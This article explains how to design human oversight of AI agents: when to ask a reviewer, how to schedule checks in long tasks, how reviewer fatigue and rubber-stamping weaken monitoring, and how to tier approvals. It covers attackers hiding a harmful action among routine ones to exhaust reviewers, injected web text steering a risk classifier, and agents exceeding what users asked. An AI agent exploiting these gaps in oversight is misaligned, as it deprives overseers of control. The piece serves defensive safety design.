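A reviewer who has 18 seconds for each request needs fewer requests, so someone has to decide which ones to drop. A request is worth sending to a person if the harm this is likely to prevent outweighs the time it takes. That depends partly on how often the person would notice the danger, so the same request can be worth sending to one reviewer but not another.

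### What is one question worth?

Suppose an action has a chance *p* of causing harm, the harm would take *L* minutes to repair, and the person would catch it with probability *d*. If asking takes *c* minutes, the software should ask when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

If an action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a loss of 5,000 minutes (about 83 hours), the expected loss without any check is 5 minutes. The table shows how much of this a half-minute question to a reviewer would save at three detection rates. The 90 per cent rate is assumed for a very attentive reviewer. The other two are the rates Anthropic's testers achieved on average and after 50 or more prompts.

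| Chance that the person catches the danger | Expected saving | Saving minus the cost of asking | Smallest expected loss that justifies asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | +4.0 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 13.6% | 0.68 minutes | +0.18 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| 5% | 0.25 minutes | −0.25 minutes | 10 minutes |

At 5 per cent, the question takes twice as much time as it saves, so it isn't worth asking. The expected loss of 5 minutes remains without it, so the action still isn't safe. A backup or a narrower permission would be a better use of the effort.

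The last column helps decide which questions to ask. In the earlier example, deploying the booking site had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing 20 hours of repairs, an expected loss of 1.2 minutes. That justifies asking the attentive reviewer but not the average tester. Deleting shared branches had a 1-in-100 chance of causing 20 hours of repairs, an expected loss of 12 minutes, which justifies asking even someone who has already answered 50 questions.

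Asking a person saves less time if an automated reviewer has already examined the action. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, its reviewer allowed 116, and the testers refused only 6 of those. If a company asked people about every action the reviewer allowed, each half-minute question would save less than two seconds on average. The possible loss would have to be nearly 1,500 hours, instead of 83, before asking saved more time than it took.

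As in the earlier calculation for the booking site, users rarely know *p* or *L*. The rule also ignores what is lost when someone refuses a harmless action by mistake. And it treats each question separately, although the timing of a check can matter as much as its subject, and each question may make the person less attentive to the next.

### Placing checks in a long task

An agent that makes a mistake early in a long task may build many further steps on it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) works out when an agent should pause for the user so that the whole task takes as little time as possible.

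They first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When the agent finished, participants usually looked at the result, searched the steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from that point. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

The model adds up the time for those four stages. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish is

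*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C*(*j*) + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *K*(*m*) + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The terms are:

- *C*(*j*), the time the user needs to check the result after step *j*
- *P*, the chance that the agent got every step since the last check right
- *V*(*j*), the expected time to finish from step *j* if the software places all later checks as well as possible
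- *F*(*m*), the chance that the first error is at step *m*
- *D*(*m*), the time to search from the last check to that error
- *K*(*m*), the time to tell the agent how to correct it
- *R*(*m*), the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*

The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time wherever the checks are placed. The software starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best place for the next check after each earlier step.

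In the study's image-editing task, the agent took 12 steps of about ten seconds each. If step 2 is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps, which takes about 110 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent redoes only three steps, which takes about 30 seconds. If the error is at step 12, the agent redoes one step either way, and the earlier check saves only some of the time spent searching for the error.

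The model assumes that the result is clearly right or wrong, that users search the steps in order because they don't know the task well, that an uncorrected error spoils later steps, and that everything before a confirmed step is correct. The last assumption is doubtful because it requires people to judge correctly at every check, and the eight participants failed to identify an error in 5 of their 40 trials. A user who wrongly confirms a step will search only the later ones and may never find the fault.

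Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedule with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 228.86 seconds with the schedule's intermediate checks and 264.70 seconds with only a final check, a reduction of 13.54 per cent. Thirty-nine participants (81 per cent) preferred the intermediate checks. These checks shortened tasks by about 29 per cent when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5 per cent when it came late.

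Every trial in this comparison appears to have contained an error. This favours intermediate checks, because when the agent gets everything right, they only add time. The participants also never tried approving every step, so the study doesn't show how much time the schedule saves over constant prompts.

How often a person should check depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. The simulated agents got 87.5 to 93 per cent of their steps right, so they would finish only about a third of tasks without an error. In a 16-step simulation, the best schedule checked after nearly every step when the agent got 70 per cent of steps right, and only at the end when it got 99 per cent right. As agents improve, saving time becomes a weaker reason to interrupt the user. Users may misjudge an agent's accuracy. Many participants thought shopping was too trivial to need many checks, although agents often failed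 at it.

The model counts only time, so it is more useful for catching clumsy work than for preventing harm. An irreversible deletion needs a check beforehand, even if the schedule would put one ten steps later. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. The chance that the reviewer catches the danger in request number *n* is

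*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they begin to tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points with each one. Reliability is 0.5 at the 50th request and 0.2 from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this formula to 125 coding-agent actions, many chosen because they were hard to judge. Fixed rules or an AI model gave each action a risk score. The software sent actions scoring above a threshold to the simulated reviewer and allowed the rest. Lowering the threshold let fewer dangerous actions through without review, but tired the reviewer sooner.

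| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, sending more requests to a person can make the system less safe. This result comes from a simulation, and no one has measured it in people. It follows from a fatigue curve that Turan explicitly assumed.

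Because reviewers tire, giving them fewer requests can help them catch more dangerous ones, but only if the software that shortens the list is fairly good at picking out harmless requests. Suppose one dangerous request sits at a random place among 100. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who checks all 100 catches it 56 per cent of the time. If the software removes 75 harmless requests and keeps the dangerous one, the reviewer is certain to catch it. Cutting the list to 25 helps as long as the software drops the dangerous request less than 44 per cent of the time. If the software drops requests at random, it loses the dangerous one 75 per cent of the time, and reviewing everything is safer.

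Attackers can exploit the same mechanism, because a harmful action is easier to miss among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, when 50 routine actions preceded the harmful one, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time against software that sent 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, but never against software that sent 26 per cent.

The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work, because two thirds of the 125 actions counted as dangerous and Turan's reviewer starts out perfect. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, though they got worse as it went on, which matches the direction of Turan's curve.

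In a study of code review, Yu and colleagues found that people approved 14.5 percentage points more of the agents' pull requests in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The rise was more closely related to the number of reviews a person had done than to the date, which is evidence against the explanation that the agents simply got better. Because the change happened over months, it is more likely to be habit than tiredness. Breaks would do less for a reviewer who has learned to expect harmless code than they might for a tired one.

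Neither study compared the total harm at different numbers of requests. Researchers could do this by giving several groups the same dangerous actions mixed with different numbers of harmless ones, using software to filter the requests for some groups, and counting the dangerous actions that get through in each group.

### When does adding a person improve the decision?

Even a fresh reviewer should get a decision only if they bring something the software lacks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

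People with AI did better than people alone (+0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

One research team's experiments show both patterns. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

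These results are mostly about older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But newer evidence on generative AI shows a similar loss. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so the data may contain errors.

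Most of this research measures how well people do a task with help, not whether they stop an agent from doing harm. Results also vary widely between experiments, so an average can't predict how one product will perform. Still, the pattern is a reason not to give people the final word on actions that software judges better. In Anthropic's experiment, letting the testers overrule the automated reviewer would have undone most of its correct blocks. Letting either the person or the reviewer block a command would avoid that, but the person then couldn't correct the reviewer's false alarms.

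The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, since the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The finding favours having people decide what they want and software check the individual commands.

### Four questions for sorting decisions

To decide which actions should go to a person, a designer can ask whether anyone can undo the action, whether it affects people other than the user, whether it depends on something only the user knows, and whether someone has to be accountable for it.

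The first two questions determine how large the loss could be. The third affects how likely the person is to catch a mistake, because people are most useful where they know more than the software. The expected-value rule leaves out accountability. A person may need to decide on a dismissal or a large payment even if software makes fewer errors, because someone has to explain the decision and reconsider it if new facts emerge.

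Guidance from Amazon's cloud business, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent performs low-risk, reversible actions alone, performs medium-risk actions with the operator aware of them, and needs approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. A companion page, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, calls for stricter approval of financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders.

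Those tiers leave out what only the user knows. Anthropic distinguishes between gaps in a plan that an agent can fill by looking things up and gaps that concern the user's preferences or intentions. Anthropic's usage study found that when Claude Code stops on its own, it most often does so to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). It also stops to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 per cent) and to get approval for an action (11 per cent).

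The table applies the four questions to actions that the booking site's agent might take.

| | Edit a project file | Pay a new supplier | Announce a price change in public | Delete customer records from the live database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, from a saved version | Often not | Only partly, since people may have copied it | Only from a working backup |
| Does it affect others? | Not until someone publishes the site | The supplier, and whoever owns the money | Everyone who reads it | Every customer in the records |
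| What might only the user know? | Usually nothing important | Whether the goods arrived | Whether the new price is final | Whether anyone still needs the records |
| Who has to answer for it? | Nobody in particular | The budget holder | The company | The person responsible for the data |
| Who should decide? | The agent | A person who sees the payee and the amount | A person who reads the final text | The person responsible, after an automated check |

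Whether an action needs a person's approval depends on the circumstances as well as the type of action. A file edit needs approval if saving the file automatically publishes the site. A $20 monthly hosting bill can fall under a spending limit that the user sets once. An agent can post the day's opening hours from a fixed template, or delete test records it created in the same session, without asking.

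Asking a person to approve only irreversible actions would remove most requests. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls from its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible. At that rate, someone whose agents take 3,000 actions a day would get about 24 requests. Some of those would be trivial, since a routine email to a customer also counts as irreversible. And some reversible actions would still need a person's approval. If an agent makes a private folder public, someone can make it private again, but a stranger may already have copied the files.

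An instruction to ask a person about "risky" actions is too vague. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions three times, each time in the role of a different reviewer. It labeled 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but a company can avoid much of the problem with concrete rules, such as requiring approval for every payment above a certain amount. AWS recommends using fixed rules to make the final decision about which actions need approval. If a language model made that decision, text that the agent had read on a web page could cause the model to classify a dangerous request as low-risk.

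The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. AWS advises passing the request to a second reviewer after a set time, and normally blocking the action if that fails.

When an agent refers a decision to a person, it should ask about something that person knows. For the branch clean-up, "Which of these fourteen branches do you still need?" is better than "Allow this command?", because the developer can answer it without interpreting the command. Three of the branches belong to a colleague, so the agent should ask the colleague about those.

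### How much should people leave to software?

AWS recommends having a person approve each consequential action and letting routine ones through. Mitchell and colleagues, who treat a reviewer's attention as scarce, similarly propose letting the agent act alone within set limits and requiring explicit verification before it starts on a consequential course of action. A person then steps in at the last point where they can still prevent harm, and does so rarely enough to have time to think.

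People may approve important requests as readily as trivial ones. In an experiment by Yan, participants who decided on every action by hand approved 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. Others wrote rules in advance and got prompts only for actions that their rules referred back to them. They approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions that reached them. The rules had already settled some actions, and the remaining ones may have seemed more acceptable, so this isn't a fair test of whether fewer prompts make people less careful. But it doesn't support the hope that people read carefully once they get fewer prompts. A company that relies on such approvals should test them with planted requests.

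Anthropic and OpenAI would have people approve plans and limits, and leave most single actions to an automated reviewer. Anthropic finds that users most want to judge the overall strategy. With OpenAI's automated reviewer, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts drive users to switch off protection altogether or to write rules that allow almost anything. They regard automated review as a compromise for now. They hope that agents will one day have the same permissions as employees, but wrote in April 2026 that agents could not yet be trusted with them.

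Yan's experiment is also the strongest evidence against relying on limits. People who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who approved each action (95 per cent confidence interval 10 to 40 points). Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, but the result was similar after Yan recruited more. It is hard to write a rule for an action nobody has thought of. Several practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that agents had stayed inside the allowed workspace but still done more than they were asked. Plans have a similar weakness. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users will approve plans they haven't meaningfully reviewed.

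Supporters can answer that the automated reviewer is meant to catch what the limits miss, and that Yan's result compares people's rules with people's approvals. That answer is strongest for plainly dangerous actions. It is weaker when the harm depends on a preference the user never expressed, because neither the limits nor the reviewer has that information. In those cases, this approach depends on the agent stopping to ask.

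These two camps disagree less about the most serious actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and AWS warns that people approve actions without thinking when every action is sent to them. The camps disagree mainly about actions of moderate risk, such as deleting a shared branch or emailing a regular customer.

Others think some agents should not be built. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the risk to people rises as users hand over more control. It opposes systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, and favours semi-autonomous ones that leave people some control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) opposes AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. By either definition, a coding agent in a well-configured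 sandbox is not fully autonomous.

Some people argue that oversight will become unnecessary as developers learn to align AI systems with their users' goals. Mitchell and colleagues respond that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

A more serious objection is that keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee control. If the user approves everything, a nominally semi-autonomous agent is fully autonomous in practice. Requiring a person can even remove a better safeguard. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software relied on the operator while Volvo's automatic braking was switched off, although simulations suggested that the braking would usually have prevented the collision. Opponents of full autonomy can accept automatic brakes, because a brake does one fixed thing and doesn't choose its own aims.

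Their case is strongest for agents that act on live systems faster than anyone can follow. If the booking site's agent changed thousands of prices a minute, a person would have almost no chance of catching a bad one in time, so the expected-value rule would not justify asking one. The company could cap how far each price may move and stop the agent automatically when bookings look abnormal. If it can't find a limit that works and can't afford the loss, it should not let the agent set prices.
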